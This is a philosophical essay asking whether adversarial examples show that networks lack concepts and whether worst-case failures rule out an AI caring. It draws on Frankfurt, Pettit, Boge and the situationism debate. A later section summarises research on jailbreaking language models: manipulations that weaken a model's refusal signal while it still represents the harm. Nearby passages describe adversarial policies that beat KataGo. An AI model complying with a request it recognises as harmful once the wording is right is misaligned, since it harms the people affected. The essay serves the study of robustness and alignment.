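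Whether an attack masks a classifier's tendency to recognise cats depends on what happens inside the classifier during the attack. If superposition causes the error, the classifier may still detect the cat's ears and whiskers while a stronger signal for "truck" overrides them, and then it is fair to call the tendency masked. But if the classifier had been recognising cats mainly by a faint texture that the attacker reversed, little of that tendency remains to be masked.

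### An internal representation that does the work

Räz looks inside the network for evidence of concepts. This account ties concepts to abilities, without requiring consciousness or mental states, and separates a concept's extension from its meaning. The extension of *cat* is all cats, and a network shows some grasp of it by responding to cats with a distinctive pattern of activity. The meaning includes how *cat* relates to other concepts. For example, a cat is an animal and usually has fur and four legs. A network that builds its response to cats out of responses to fur, paws and ears has captured part of the meaning.

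*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. That part must activate when the network receives an instance of the concept, and removing or altering it must eliminate the concept's contribution to the network's answers.

The evidence that single units meet these conditions is weak. In network dissection, researchers compare the area of a picture that activates a unit with the outlines people have drawn around objects. The score is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together. The best published examples scored only about 30%, and a unit needed only 4% to count as detecting a concept. One network had up to 37 units for "airplane". In a follow-up experiment, removing units reduced accuracy on the affected categories by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case.

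This counts against the idea that each concept has its own unit, but a network could still spread a concept over many units. Researchers can also look for a direction in the activity of a whole layer that separates pictures with some property from pictures without it, then test whether moving along that direction changes the network's answers. They found this way that a network used colours such as red to classify fire engines. But if all the basketballs in the examples are orange, the direction may stand for *orange* rather than *basketball*. Räz raises the same worry that a network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see a plane.

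A classifier could meet this standard for *cat* and still label the altered photograph "truck". Räz suggests that a network's internal state may fail to represent anything when it is given an adversarial example, but allows that such examples may instead involve useful patterns or artefacts. Even if a network fails to represent the cat in one image, it can still represent cats in others.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* is more critical, arguing that networks often fail to learn which features matter most. Even if a panda's texture looks "gibbonish" to a classifier, the animal's shape should outweigh it. If having a concept includes knowing which features matter most, a classifier that gives a faint pattern more weight than an animal's shape lacks the concept, though it has some of the ingredients.

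### Inference and recombination

More demanding accounts require a concept to work together with other concepts. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, draws on two of them. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp looks for representations that an animal can recombine and can use when what they represent is absent. A dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, but a third only as a threat, seems to represent the individuals separately from the roles.

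Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels argue that having a concept requires a small network of connected concepts. Their model case is Alex, a parrot that could answer questions about whether two objects were the same or different, and in what respect, such as colour or shape, even with objects it had never seen. On their account, an animal that has the concept of one colour must also have concepts of a contrasting colour and of at least two properties of another sort, such as two shapes, that it can combine with the colours.

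A classifier that can only output one of ten labels does not meet this standard even on unaltered images. It cannot report that two cats differ in colour but not in shape, or predict what would happen if the truck rolled towards the cat. Its failure on adversarial images therefore adds little evidence that it lacks the concept.

But networks can meet parts of the demanding standard. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) turned the philosopher Jerry Fodor's criteria for concepts into tests on a simple visual task. Several kinds of network passed the tests for concepts that were tied to the world, separable from one another and reusable. The study left open whether those concepts caused the networks' behaviour in the right way.

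Current vision-language models can also explain how cats differ from trucks and answer new questions that combine the two. Yet attacks such as the one by Zhao and colleagues often mislead them, so a system can reason well about a kind of thing and still misidentify it in an altered picture.

### Stand-ins for concepts

Boge doubts that networks have concepts but thinks they develop "functional concept proxies", which do the same job within limits. Something inside a network is a functional concept proxy relative to a set of tasks if it plays the same causal roles as a concept in all those tasks but fails to do so in some task outside the set. By this definition, the classifier has a proxy for *cat* relative to the task of sorting ordinary photographs, and classifying the altered photograph falls outside that task.

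The definition alone can't show that networks lack concepts, because human concepts also fail in some tasks. Boge relies on the kind of failure. In one experiment, researchers switched off units in a network that generated pictures of rooms and outdoor scenes. When they switched off the units associated with trees, fewer trees appeared, so those units functioned partly as a concept would. But other units produced greyish-violet smudges, and switching those off improved the pictures. Boge argues that a person would never learn a meaningful connection between beds and smudges. If the network treats the two alike, it has probably learned correlations between patterns of pixels and nothing about beds.

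Boge considers adversarial examples more direct but perhaps weaker evidence of the same thing. Suppose Alex had recognised a yellow ellipse as round but failed to do so after someone stretched it slightly and darkened the yellow. Boge thinks we would conclude that Alex had only learned to group certain stimuli together. Boge also imagines a police officer who fails to recognise a wanted man wearing a little make-up.

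Neither case fully matches an adversarial attack. The attacker searches a vast number of possible touches of make-up for one that works on this particular officer, rather than applying one at random. Nobody knows how an officer would do against that. The smudges aren't conclusive either, since a painter can drip paint on a picture of a bed and still know what a bed is. Boge also presents the case against concepts as a reason for caution, not as proof, and expected that systems with several kinds of input would make it much more defensible to attribute concepts to networks. The vision-language models now in everyday use are such systems.

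### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does. The painter's drip is an error of performance, as is "I swimmed yesterday" when said by a fluent English speaker who knows the past tense of "swim". In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argues that people who compare human and machine vision should make the same distinction.

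Babies, for example, drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats without support. They seem to expect things to fall and to lack only the motor control to act on that expectation. Working around a physical limit can also provide evidence of a real difference in ability. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers taught one, named Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs but never the grammar, which made it more reasonable to conclude that he lacked the ability for language itself.

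Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or matching the task to each. Elsayed and colleagues gave networks a human limit by blurring pictures before passing them on. Zhou and Firestone gave people a network's limit by making them choose from its labels, though Dujmović and colleagues found much less agreement between people and networks than the headline figures suggested. Tests with small crops of photographs are an example of matching the task. People recognise a crop until it shrinks below a certain size, then suddenly fail, while networks had seemed to get worse gradually. But the researchers had chosen the crops to suit people. When crops were chosen to suit networks, the networks' accuracy also dropped suddenly.

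The limits of human eyesight may explain why people don't react to an adversarial perturbation, but not why a classifier stops responding to the cat in a picture and labels it "truck". A missing label doesn't explain the error either, since "cat" was one of the options. The classifier does get only one pass over the picture, though. If more processing with the same parameters restored the right answer, then limited processing, rather than a missing concept, could explain the error.

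One of Firestone's examples seems to stretch the distinction too far. Many networks classify a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant as an elephant. When researchers trained a network on pictures whose texture no longer predicted the label, it began to classify by shape. Firestone concludes that such networks could always have used shape but had no need to. But training changes a network's parameters, so it may have given the network a new ability. Firestone's example of missing competence is an English speaker who doesn't understand Mandarin, and that person could learn Mandarin too. For the same reason, the success of adversarial training doesn't show that the ordinary classifier already had the competence that the trained network acquired.

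Firestone ends with a failure that the distinction between performance and competence doesn't explain away. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge abstract relations between simple shapes. The networks learned many of them, such as whether one shape was inside another, but stayed at or near chance in judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. The shapes were easy to see, and people and networks chose between the same two answers. Even ducklings can learn similar tasks. Those networks therefore seem to have lacked the ability to judge sameness, the kind of ability that persuaded Newen and Bartels that Alex the parrot had concepts.

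### How much does a network count as a cat?

The best evidence that a classifier's category differs from the human one comes from pictures with no cat in them. It appears in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, which Alessandro Salvatore, Stanislav Fort (of the ensemble defence) and Surya Ganguli posted in March 2026. They studied the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a category $c$, which they call its perceptual manifold:

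$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

$D$ is the number of pixel values, 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 picture, and $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability the network gives to category $c$ for image $x$. There are too many of these images to list, so the team sampled them. They started from random static, repeatedly nudged the pixels in the direction that raised the probability of "cat", and stopped when that probability passed 0.9. They did this up to a million times and measured how many independent ways the resulting images varied.

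Their main measure is the participation ratio,

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the images along the $j$-th of their independent directions. If images vary equally in three directions, $d$ is 3. If the variances are 4, 1 and 1, it is $6^2/18 = 2$, because one direction accounts for most of the variation. A second measure estimates dimension from the distances between each image and its two nearest neighbours. With a limited number of samples it comes out too low for complicated sets, so the larger figures are lower bounds.

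| Images | Pixel values | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one category | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Images an ordinary classifier confidently puts in that category | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| The same for the most robust classifiers | 3,072 | about 250 | about 150 |
| Larger photographs of one kind of scene | 150,528 | about 20 | about 45 |
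| Images that the model CLIP matches strongly to a description of such a scene | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

The paper's opening illustration compares 3,060 dimensions with about 20, but those figures come from different measures. The participation ratio gives 3,060 and 10, while the nearest-neighbour estimate gives at least 500 and 20. Either gap implies an enormous difference in the number of possible images, which grows exponentially with dimension. If each independent direction allowed ten distinguishable settings, ten directions would give $10^{10}$ images and 3,060 would give $10^{3060}$. Nearly all the sampled images look like static to people.

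This suggests a geometric explanation of adversarial examples. In a simplified model, each dimension along which a category cannot vary adds an average of 1/6 to the squared distance between a random image and the category. With 3,072 pixel values and a category of only a few dimensions, the squared distance is about 500, roughly the same as between two random images. In simulations, it fell to about 50 when the category filled all the dimensions. If "truck" fills nearly all of image space, every picture of a cat is close to an image the network would label "truck".

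### The nonsense prompt and the 18 networks

Salvatore and colleagues also tested whether the static comes from making a network choose among ten labels, one of which must score highest. They used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP scores how well one picture fits one description, so it doesn't have to choose among labels. Images matching "a photo of a bedroom" still filled most of the available dimensions.

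As a control, the team used a string of random letters as the description. The images that CLIP matched to it had statistically indistinguishable dimensions and also looked like static. A pessimist can say that, by this measure, CLIP's category *bedroom* has no more structure than its response to gibberish. But CLIP presumably has no concept of gibberish, so the high dimension may reflect how the model responds to unnatural images in general rather than what it has learned about bedrooms.

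The threshold is another reason for doubt, because it would exclude typical photographs of the thing described. The team counted an image only if its similarity to the description was at least 0.6. Ordinary photographs typically score about 0.3 against a simple description such as "an image of a cat", and static scores about 0.25. Robust classifiers have a milder version of this problem, since their confidence is usually only 60–70% on test pictures they classify correctly, below the 90% required.

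If the geometric explanation is right, more robust networks should have categories of lower dimension, and random images should lie further from those categories. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, none of which had been trained to reduce the dimension of its categories. A network with 43% robust accuracy still had categories of between 1,397 and 3,016 dimensions, and its sampled images were unrecognisable. In images sampled from a network with 71% robust accuracy, people could recognise the horse, dog and deer, whose categories had 140, 133 and 80 dimensions. Even in the most robust networks, the main directions of variation matched those of real photographs little better than chance.

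These results show only a correlation, and adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise robustness separately. The dimension is also not quite an independent explanation, because a high dimension partly restates the fact that a small change can push almost any image into the category. The samples began as static, which varies in all 3,072 directions. If a tiny change is enough to make the network accept an image, the accepted images will still vary in nearly all of those directions.

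The human side of the comparison is weaker still, because Salvatore and colleagues tested no people. They measured collections of photographs, but people would also see cats in drawings and in the same photographs with faint static added. This larger set of images also extends in all 3,072 directions, because people would still see a cat after a faint change to any pixel. It probably extends only a little way in most of those directions, so its participation ratio might still be low, but nobody has measured it.

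People would not accept the static itself as a cat, however, so the ordinary network's category contains a vast number of images that the human category excludes. Someone who thinks a concept consists of everything it would ever be applied to should conclude that the network's concept isn't *cat*, but someone who thinks it is an ability to deal with real cats can reply that a network built to sort photographs never had to learn what to do with static.

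### Are they alien concepts?

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* recounts that adversarial examples led people to describe the intelligence of networks as "alien" and "brittle". Calling a network brittle suggests that it applies a concept badly, while calling it alien suggests that it may be applying a different concept correctly.

The argument that classifiers use alien concepts, ones people don't have, is that the patterns which fool one network often fool others and also help to label new photographs. The errors therefore look more like consistent use of such a concept than like accidents. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* speculates that there are probably many more concepts useful for prediction alone that people don't use than ones they do.

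The philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" shows how such a concept could go unnoticed. Something is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so we can't tell from the evidence alone which word a learner has in mind. Similarly, we can't tell from a set of photographs whether a network has learned *cat* or some other category that contains the same photographs. An adversarial example is an image that belongs to one of these categories but not the other.

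Boge finds this reading contrived because it implies that a tiny change can turn a clear instance of the alien concept into a clear instance of another. That is a fair objection to inventing a new concept for every error, but it is weaker when many networks make the same error. Even then, the networks might share a fragile early stage of pixel processing that passes a distorted signal to later stages, which have learned something much like *cat*, just as a person with distorted vision can still have ordinary concepts. The difference matters in practice because better early processing might fix a distorted signal but wouldn't replace an alien category with a human one.

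### Three verdicts on the classifier

If a classifier labels a picture of a cat "truck", any of the following conclusions could be true, but other observations would help decide between them.

| Verdict | Observations that would favour it |
|---|---|
| It has the human concept and applies it imperfectly | Under attack, the network still carries a signal based on the cat's shape, ears and fur, and something else overrides it. More processing with the same parameters restores "cat". |
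| It has a different concept that overlaps with the human one on ordinary photographs | Networks with different designs and training methods agree with one another, and disagree with people, about which new images are cats. Someone can state the rule they follow and use it to predict further cases. |
| It has no concept | Errors differ from one network to the next. Whatever responds to cats can't be combined with other representations or reused in new tasks, and removing it makes little difference to the network's answers. |

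The evidence is mixed. Attacks that transfer between networks suggest that the networks have learned a different concept from the one people use, but Li and colleagues found poor transfer between training methods, and Nakkiran built attacks that hardly transferred at all. Networks often reuse what they have learned when given a new task, which counts against the view that they have no concepts. Perturbations made with robust networks can change what people see, so those networks must share some of the features that people use, but the networks still disagree with people about many unusual images.

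It is hard to argue that an ordinary classifier with a fixed list of labels has the concept *cat* but applies it imperfectly, unless having a concept only means sorting ordinary photographs well. The classifier gives too much weight to patterns that should hardly count, and it confidently assigns labels to static. These errors don't show whether it has a different concept or none at all. Its inability to combine *cat* with other concepts suggests that it has none, but that inability is unrelated to adversarial attacks.

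The view that a model has the concept of a cat but misperceives an altered picture is much more plausible for a vision-language model that can describe cats, reason about them and recognise them in ordinary photographs and drawings. The fault may lie in how the model processes images. One could test this by checking whether, during the attack, it still correctly answers questions about a cat described in words. If it did, its error on the altered picture would be evidence of faulty image processing rather than a missing concept.

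## Does caring demand more robustness than having a concept does?

The hopeful argument's third premise is that worst-case failure rules out caring if and only if it rules out having a concept. Someone could reject this premise while accepting that a vision-language model has the concept *cat* and merely misperceives a picture altered by an attacker. We forgive a friend who walks past without recognising us much more easily than one who recognises us and sells our address to a burglar, even once. Caring may therefore tolerate some failures at least as well as having a concept does, but tolerate others much less well.

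### What caring consists in

In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (2005) distinguishes caring about something from merely wanting it. Someone may idly want to flick a crumb off the table, but they wouldn't mind if the desire vanished before they acted on it. Someone who cares about a thing also wants to keep wanting it. They feel that neglecting the desire is a lapse, and they try to renew it if it fades. Frankfurt describes love as a kind of caring that nobody can start or stop at will, directed at the good of the loved thing for its own sake.

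This account leaves room for failure, since nobody would need to refresh a desire that never faded. Frankfurt also allows that people sometimes act against their own will. In one example, a father who adores his son suddenly feels a desire to kill him, and does everything he can to block it. In Frankfurt's view, the desire doesn't give the father even a weak reason to act, but a rejected desire can still overpower a person. If that happened here, the killing wouldn't by itself show that the father had never loved his son.

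Frankfurt is stricter about what people are willing to consider. David Hume wrote that reason doesn't forbid preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. Frankfurt replies that a person with that preference has a defective will, and that something is wrong even with a person who has to think it over before deciding to spare the world. In his view, a rational person could not choose the world's destruction under any circumstances. This is a worst-case standard, because a person fails it if they would make that choice in even one circumstance. But it applies to choices that are unthinkable for nearly everyone, and much of what people care about is not like that. A baseball fan can care who wins the batting title and still stop following it for a good enough reason.

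A caring person's actions also depend on their beliefs. For Frankfurt, a lover who believes that an action will benefit the beloved already has a reason to do it. If the belief is false, the lover may do harm even though love was the motive.

Frankfurt ties caring to the ability to reflect on one's own desires, which he thinks small children and other animals lack. Agnieszka Jaworska (2007), in *Caring and Internality*, objects that young children and people with Alzheimer's disease can care, so caring can't depend on reflection. According to Packard's summary in *Marginal Agents* (2023), Jaworska holds that people who care about something are emotionally tied to how it fares. For example, someone who cares about their father feels joy when he succeeds and sorrow when he suffers.

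One of Jaworska's cases is Mrs Rogoff, who had been an excellent cook and developed dementia in her early eighties. She became upset whenever her housekeeper, Fran, took over the cooking, so Fran found small kitchen tasks for her to do. Mrs Rogoff could no longer cook as she used to, but she still cared about being a good cook. Her distress was evidence of that. If she had watched Fran with indifference, it would have been reasonable to conclude that she had stopped caring. On this view, caring requires the right emotions to keep appearing as circumstances change, but it doesn't require continued success.

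Some philosophers think caring also includes a disposition to pay attention. A father who loves his daughter will tend to notice that she has gone quiet, and if he never does, that counts against the claim that he cares. So someone who fails to notice something may have poor eyesight, or may not have cared enough to look.

### How robust love and honesty have to be

Philip Pettit argues more directly in *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015) that caring requires robustness. He pairs each of several relationships or virtues with a simpler benefit. Love provides care, friendship provides favour, honesty provides truth-telling and respect provides non-interference. A person can provide the benefit without having the relationship or virtue. Someone who tells the truth only because it happens to benefit them is not being honest, and the listener remains exposed to a lie whenever lying would be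 more advantageous. Honesty requires being disposed to tell the truth in other circumstances too, including inconvenient ones.

In *Restating the claims*, a reply to critics, Pettit (2018) holds that love requires care to persist even in extremely improbable scenarios. In Oscar Wilde's *The Importance of Being Earnest*, Gwendolen is set on loving a man called Ernest, but her suitor's name is really Jack. If she would stop caring for him on learning his name, then on Pettit's view she doesn't love him, however unlikely she is to find out.

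This demand has the same form as worst-case robustness. Let $b(s)$ be 1 if a person would provide the benefit in scenario $s$ and 0 if they would not, and let $R$ be the set of scenarios that matter. An average-case standard would ask for a high value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \in R}\,[\,b(s)\,],$$

while Pettit's standard, taken strictly, is

$$\min_{s \in R}\, b(s) = 1.$$

A partner who would provide care in all but one of a million equally likely scenarios scores 0.999999 on the first measure and 0 on the second. The usual standard for having a concept is closer to the average. People count as having the concept *cat* if they sort cats competently, even if they fail on a rare, peculiar picture. If these were the only considerations, the third premise would be false, because caring would require much more robustness than having a concept does.

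However, Pettit limits $R$ in several ways. The person must need the benefit in the scenario, since a friend who keeps doing unwanted favours is just meddling. Nothing may outweigh the need, so love doesn't require caring for a partner in a way that risks another person's life. The carer must also be able to act, which excludes scenarios where something blocks them or where a psychological condition would excuse the failure by ordinary standards. Scenarios where the love has already ended don't count either, because the question is what someone who loves now would do.

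The perturbation budget for images allows every change up to a certain size and excludes every larger one. Pettit's range depends instead on whether a change gives a good reason or an excuse for withholding care. It can therefore include a huge change, such as a partner becoming paralysed, and exclude a tiny one, such as a wrong label on a medicine bottle that leads the carer to give the wrong dose.

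Even within this range, Pettit requires only that love guarantee care or come close to it, which it may do by strengthening the protection without making it absolute. Excuses could also make the standard meaningless, since everyone would count as loving if every failure were excused. Among people, shared practices of blame and forgiveness limit what counts as an excuse. Nobody has comparable practices for machines, so applying Pettit's standard to one requires a judgement that the theory doesn't supply.

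### Why improbable betrayals matter

Pettit explains why we should care about scenarios that will almost certainly never happen. We want to make harm from natural dangers improbable, which is why we are happy to be vaccinated against a virus. When the danger comes from another person's free choice, we want more than a low probability of harm. We are glad to have the law's protection even if other people are perfectly well disposed towards us, because without it we would depend on their continuing to feel that way. Love and honesty similarly protect us against the other person's weakness, whims and hostile moods, and against any wish to have power over us, because a person who acts from love doesn't calculate each time whether doing so is worthwhile.

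Benjamin Ferguson defends a rival account, on which we value robustness because it increases how many loving or friendly acts we can expect. On this view, a one-in-a-million betrayal would count for about a millionth as much as a certain one, and the standard for caring would be closer to average-case. Pettit replies that the two views largely converge, because the way to perform more loving acts is to act out of love on each occasion, which already involves being robust on that occasion.

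Pettit's explanation implies that the demand for security covers failures of will but not honest mistakes. A carer who misreads a label isn't being weak, capricious or hostile. Misreading is more like catching a virus, a danger we reasonably want to make rare. So the argument for counting improbable failures, which makes caring look demanding, doesn't apply to failures of recognition.

Robustness isn't enough for caring, either. In a review of *The Robust Demands of the Good*, Hurley imagines that someone has permanently conditioned a stranger, as in *A Clockwork Orange*, to do Hurley favours in every circumstance. The stranger might be more reliable than Hurley's friends but wouldn't be a friend. Similarly, behaving well on every possible input wouldn't prove that a machine cared.

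### A nurse who harms a patient

Suppose a nurse has looked after a patient well for months, then one night gives an injection that seriously harms the patient. What we can infer about the nurse depends on why it happened.

| Why the nurse gave the injection | Did the nurse see that it would do harm? | Does it count against caring? |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer mislabelled the vial | No | No, unless there was an obvious reason to check |
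| Someone had secretly drugged the nurse | Perhaps, but the drug had taken away self-control | Hardly at all |
| A clever argument that the injection would help | No | Little, if the argument would persuade a careful nurse |
| A clever argument that this patient's suffering doesn't matter | Yes | Yes |
| A bribe of £50 | Yes | Yes, more than any of the others |

The nurse with the mislabelled vial is like Frankfurt's lover with a false belief. The nurse meant to help and had good reason to think the injection would. The drugged nurse's caring may be a masked disposition, which is present but cannot show itself. If so, the nurse would probably be horrified once the drug wore off.

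Arguments are harder to classify because they can work in different ways. One might change only the nurse's beliefs about the medicine, in which case it works like a false label. Another might persuade the nurse that harming this patient is the only way to save five others. If that is true, Pettit could say that a more important need outweighs the patient's. If it is false, the nurse has made a mistake about the facts, but we would still wonder how quickly the nurse was persuaded. A nurse who accepts an argument that the patient's suffering doesn't matter has stopped caring about the patient, at least for the moment.

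Pettit thinks people should normally act from love or honesty without weighing up the consequences, but should set these dispositions aside when there are signs that following them would be wrong. He compares this to a cowboy who lets the cattle find their own way and steps in only when one strays. Hurley objects that if the right act is the one with the best overall outcome, people will have to set honesty aside whenever a lie would do more good than the truth, and someone who does that so often isn't honest. A manipulator could also fake the signs that a disposition should be set aside. A nurse who treats some harms as unthinkable is safer from such a manipulator, but might also refuse to cause a harm that a real emergency justified.

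The bribe is the strongest evidence against caring because the nurse knew what the injection would do and gave it for £50. Most people would accept a threat to kill the nurse's own child as at least a partial excuse. If caring required withstanding every possible threat and temptation, probably nobody would care about anyone. Even the small bribe isn't conclusive. A nurse who took the money, was appalled an hour later and ran back with an antidote might have cared all along, though too weakly to refuse. Frankfurt's account predicts this reaction, because a person who cares feels neglect as a lapse.

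Of these cases, the perturbed image most resembles the mislabelled vial, since the system acts on a wrong answer about what is in front of it. The classifier's mistake is worse, though, because a false label would mislead any careful nurse, while the altered photograph still plainly shows a cat. A closer match would be a nurse who reads "morphine" on a correctly labelled vial of saline because of a faint smudge that nobody else would notice. We would doubt this nurse's ability to read labels and want someone else to give the injections, but we wouldn't conclude that the nurse didn't care about patients.

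### Do bad situations show that people lack character?

Psychologists have found something like adversarial examples for human conduct. Upton describes experiments in which a change to the situation that seems morally innocuous leads people to behave in dubious or even appalling ways. In the most famous, Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The volunteers didn't know the shocks were fake. In the standard version, 26 of the 40 continued to the highest level because a man in a laboratory coat told them to. In another experiment, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students past a man slumped in a doorway. About 63% of those with time to spare offered help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late.

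John Doris, in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (1998), and Gilbert Harman used such results to argue that few people have virtues like compassion or honesty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character*, they reason that if people generally had these traits, most would behave in a certain way across many kinds of situation, but experiments find that most don't. So the traits, understood in this broad way, aren't widespread. Doris and Harman accept that people have stable "local" traits. Webber's *Virtue, Character and Situation* (2006) gives an example from this debate of a person who lacks courage in general but is reliably courageous when sailing in rough weather.

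This applies the pessimist's reasoning about classifiers to people. Good behaviour in ordinary situations had suggested a general trait, and a small change revealed a narrower one. A local trait also resembles one of Boge's functional concept proxies, which do a concept's job within a limited set of tasks. If the nurse had only a local trait, the nurse would care for patients on a normal ward under normal supervision but have no settled tendency to do so in other conditions.

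Sreenivasan, in *Errors about errors*, replies that the psychological evidence does not refute the existence of character traits, and offers limited experimental evidence in their favour. One difficulty is deciding which situations test the same trait. A child who pockets coins found on a table may think of it as "finders keepers", and so may be honest by the child's own understanding of honesty. The experimenters also mostly observed each person only once, and a single failure is weak evidence of how someone behaves over many occasions.

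Another reply is that the argument, if it worked, would force us to give up on practical reasoning as well as character. *Lack of character?* (2013) quotes the philosopher Rachana Kamtekar, who points out that if subtle features of a situation determined what people did, no ordinary strategy would let them take charge of their circumstances. Kamtekar thinks such pessimism is premature. This reply shows how much a standard of near-perfect consistency would exclude, but Doris could still be right, since an unwelcome conclusion may be true.

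The replies seem strong enough to show that one bad act in a laboratory doesn't prove a complete absence of compassion. They are weaker against the claim that most people's compassion is less consistent than it looks. The people in these experiments also failed in different ways. Many of Milgram's volunteers sweated, trembled and protested while they continued, so they plainly believed they were hurting someone. Some of Darley and Batson's hurried students seem not to have realized that the man might need help. To that extent, those students resemble the fooled classifier, while Milgram's volunteers resemble the bribed nurse, though they were swayed by an authority's orders instead of a bribe.

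### Seeing the harm and doing it anyway

A fooled classifier fails to recognise what is in the picture, whereas an agent can recognise a harm correctly and still cause it. An ordinary classifier can't fail in this second way, because its only task is to label the picture.

The third premise doesn't account for this difference. Failing to recognise harm counts against caring no more than it counts against having the concept of harm, and often less, because people who care can be badly misinformed. But if a system recognises harm and isn't moved by it, that counts heavily against caring and hardly at all against having the concept, as with the bribed nurse, who understands harm as well as anyone. So the premise is false as it stands, though a version limited to failures of recognition is plausible. The optimist can conclude from that version that some worst-case failures are compatible with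 caring, but the conclusion doesn't extend to a system that knowingly does harm when someone words a request in the right way.

KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human, is a clear case of failed recognition in a system that also acts. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program purely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Amateurs could beat this second program. It beat KataGo mainly by luring it into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method and beat a KataGo-based program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

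KataGo still seems to be trying to win in these games, in the limited sense that it selects moves by their estimated chance of winning. But its estimates wrongly showed an almost certain win until shortly before it lost the ring. Letting KataGo search further ahead reduced its losses without eliminating them, which also suggests that the problem was failing to detect the danger. This is about as close as a machine comes to the nurse with the mislabelled vial, though the comparison doesn't require KataGo to care about Go.

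An earlier attack by the same team is harder to classify. It led KataGo to pass, ending the game, in a position most human players would consider winning. The researchers scored the game under strict computer rules, and a few stray enemy stones remained in KataGo's territory, so KataGo lost. One could say that KataGo misjudged the position, or that it was playing a slightly different game from the one being scored.

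Teaching Go AIs to see the danger better turned out to be hard. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, including repeated training against new attackers and a different network design. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood new attackers trained against them. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations of the ring trick. So a failure of recognition may be innocent and still be persistent enough for an opponent to exploit repeatedly.

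### What manipulated language models represent

Language models that refuse harmful requests can be persuaded to comply. Whether they still detect the harm when they comply matters for the third premise. Researchers investigate this by looking for a direction in a model's internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, as others looked for the direction that an image network used for *red*.

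*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that the models it examined had one direction in their internal activity for whether a request was harmful and another for whether to refuse it. Pushing a model's activity along the harmfulness direction made it treat harmless requests as harmful, while pushing along the refusal direction made it refuse without changing its assessment of the request. Some successful jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal largely intact. In those cases, the model looks more like the bribed nurse, who knows the act is harmful, than like the nurse who doesn't know she has the wrong vial.

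Other manipulations seem to affect the model's recognition of harm. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery found that effective manipulations often reduced the model's internal signal that a request was harmful. So the answer probably varies across manipulations and models.

Neither result is clear evidence of a motive. A direction that separates harmful from harmless requests may track a request's topic rather than a judgement that complying would hurt someone. A pharmacist who fills a prescription for a dangerous drug also knows that the drug is dangerous, and is doing nothing wrong. A model might likewise represent a subject as dangerous but be misled about who is asking and why, which would again be a failure of recognition. To show that a model knowingly did harm, researchers would have to find that it correctly represented the consequences of its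 answer and gave the answer anyway. Even that would count against caring only if there were reason to think that the model cared about anything, and had not just learned when to refuse.

### Can values have adversarial examples at all?

Some people who work on AI safety suggest that human values have adversarial examples too. Our values may lead us to sensible judgments in familiar circumstances but nearly random ones elsewhere. New technology could then put people in situations where their values lead them to bad judgments, for instance by offering far more addictive games, or moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

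One objection is that an image has a correct label that doesn't depend on the classifier. A picture of a cat shows a cat however the network classifies it. But if someone's values favour spending life in a virtual world, there may be no independent standard by which those values are mistaken. A person faced with a completely alien choice might also be indifferent between the options, which isn't a mistake either.

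Many apparent examples survive this objection because they involve factual mistakes. Moving photographs may persuade people to donate to a charity that helps nobody. The donors want to help people, so their values haven't failed. They are mistaken about whether the charity does so, which is a factual error, as in the case of the mislabelled vial.

Other cases involve a conflict within one person. A gambler who hates gambling may be unable to walk past a machine designed to be irresistible. On Frankfurt's account, the gambler acts on a desire they reject, against their own will. This is a failure by the gambler's own commitments, so nobody has to appeal to an objective morality. Frankfurt even says people can be wrong about what they should care about, because what they can't help caring about is a fact about them that they don't control.

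A mistake is much harder to find when an argument changes someone's values completely and the person has no regrets. Defenders of the idea say that some values are more arbitrary than others, and that a value someone learned as a child, or has thought about deeply, has a better claim than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain. Frankfurt would probably reject this appeal to origins, because he thinks people make an attitude their own by accepting it, however they came to have it. He also thinks that someone who loves suffering or death for its own sake has a deformed will but has made no error, since no evidence or argument could prove that will false. A believer in objective moral truths could call the change a mistake, but would then have to defend those truths.

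People who don't notice at first that their values have misfired may still find out later or from someone else. They usually correct a misread picture on a longer look, and someone swept up by a bad argument may see through it a week later, or when a friend objects. Without this possibility, anyone hoping to guard against such cases would face a dilemma, because either people could never tell that their values had misfired, and so couldn't correct the problem, or they could tell, and so their values as a whole weren't fooled. Later correction does little good, though, if the person has already acted on the mistake.

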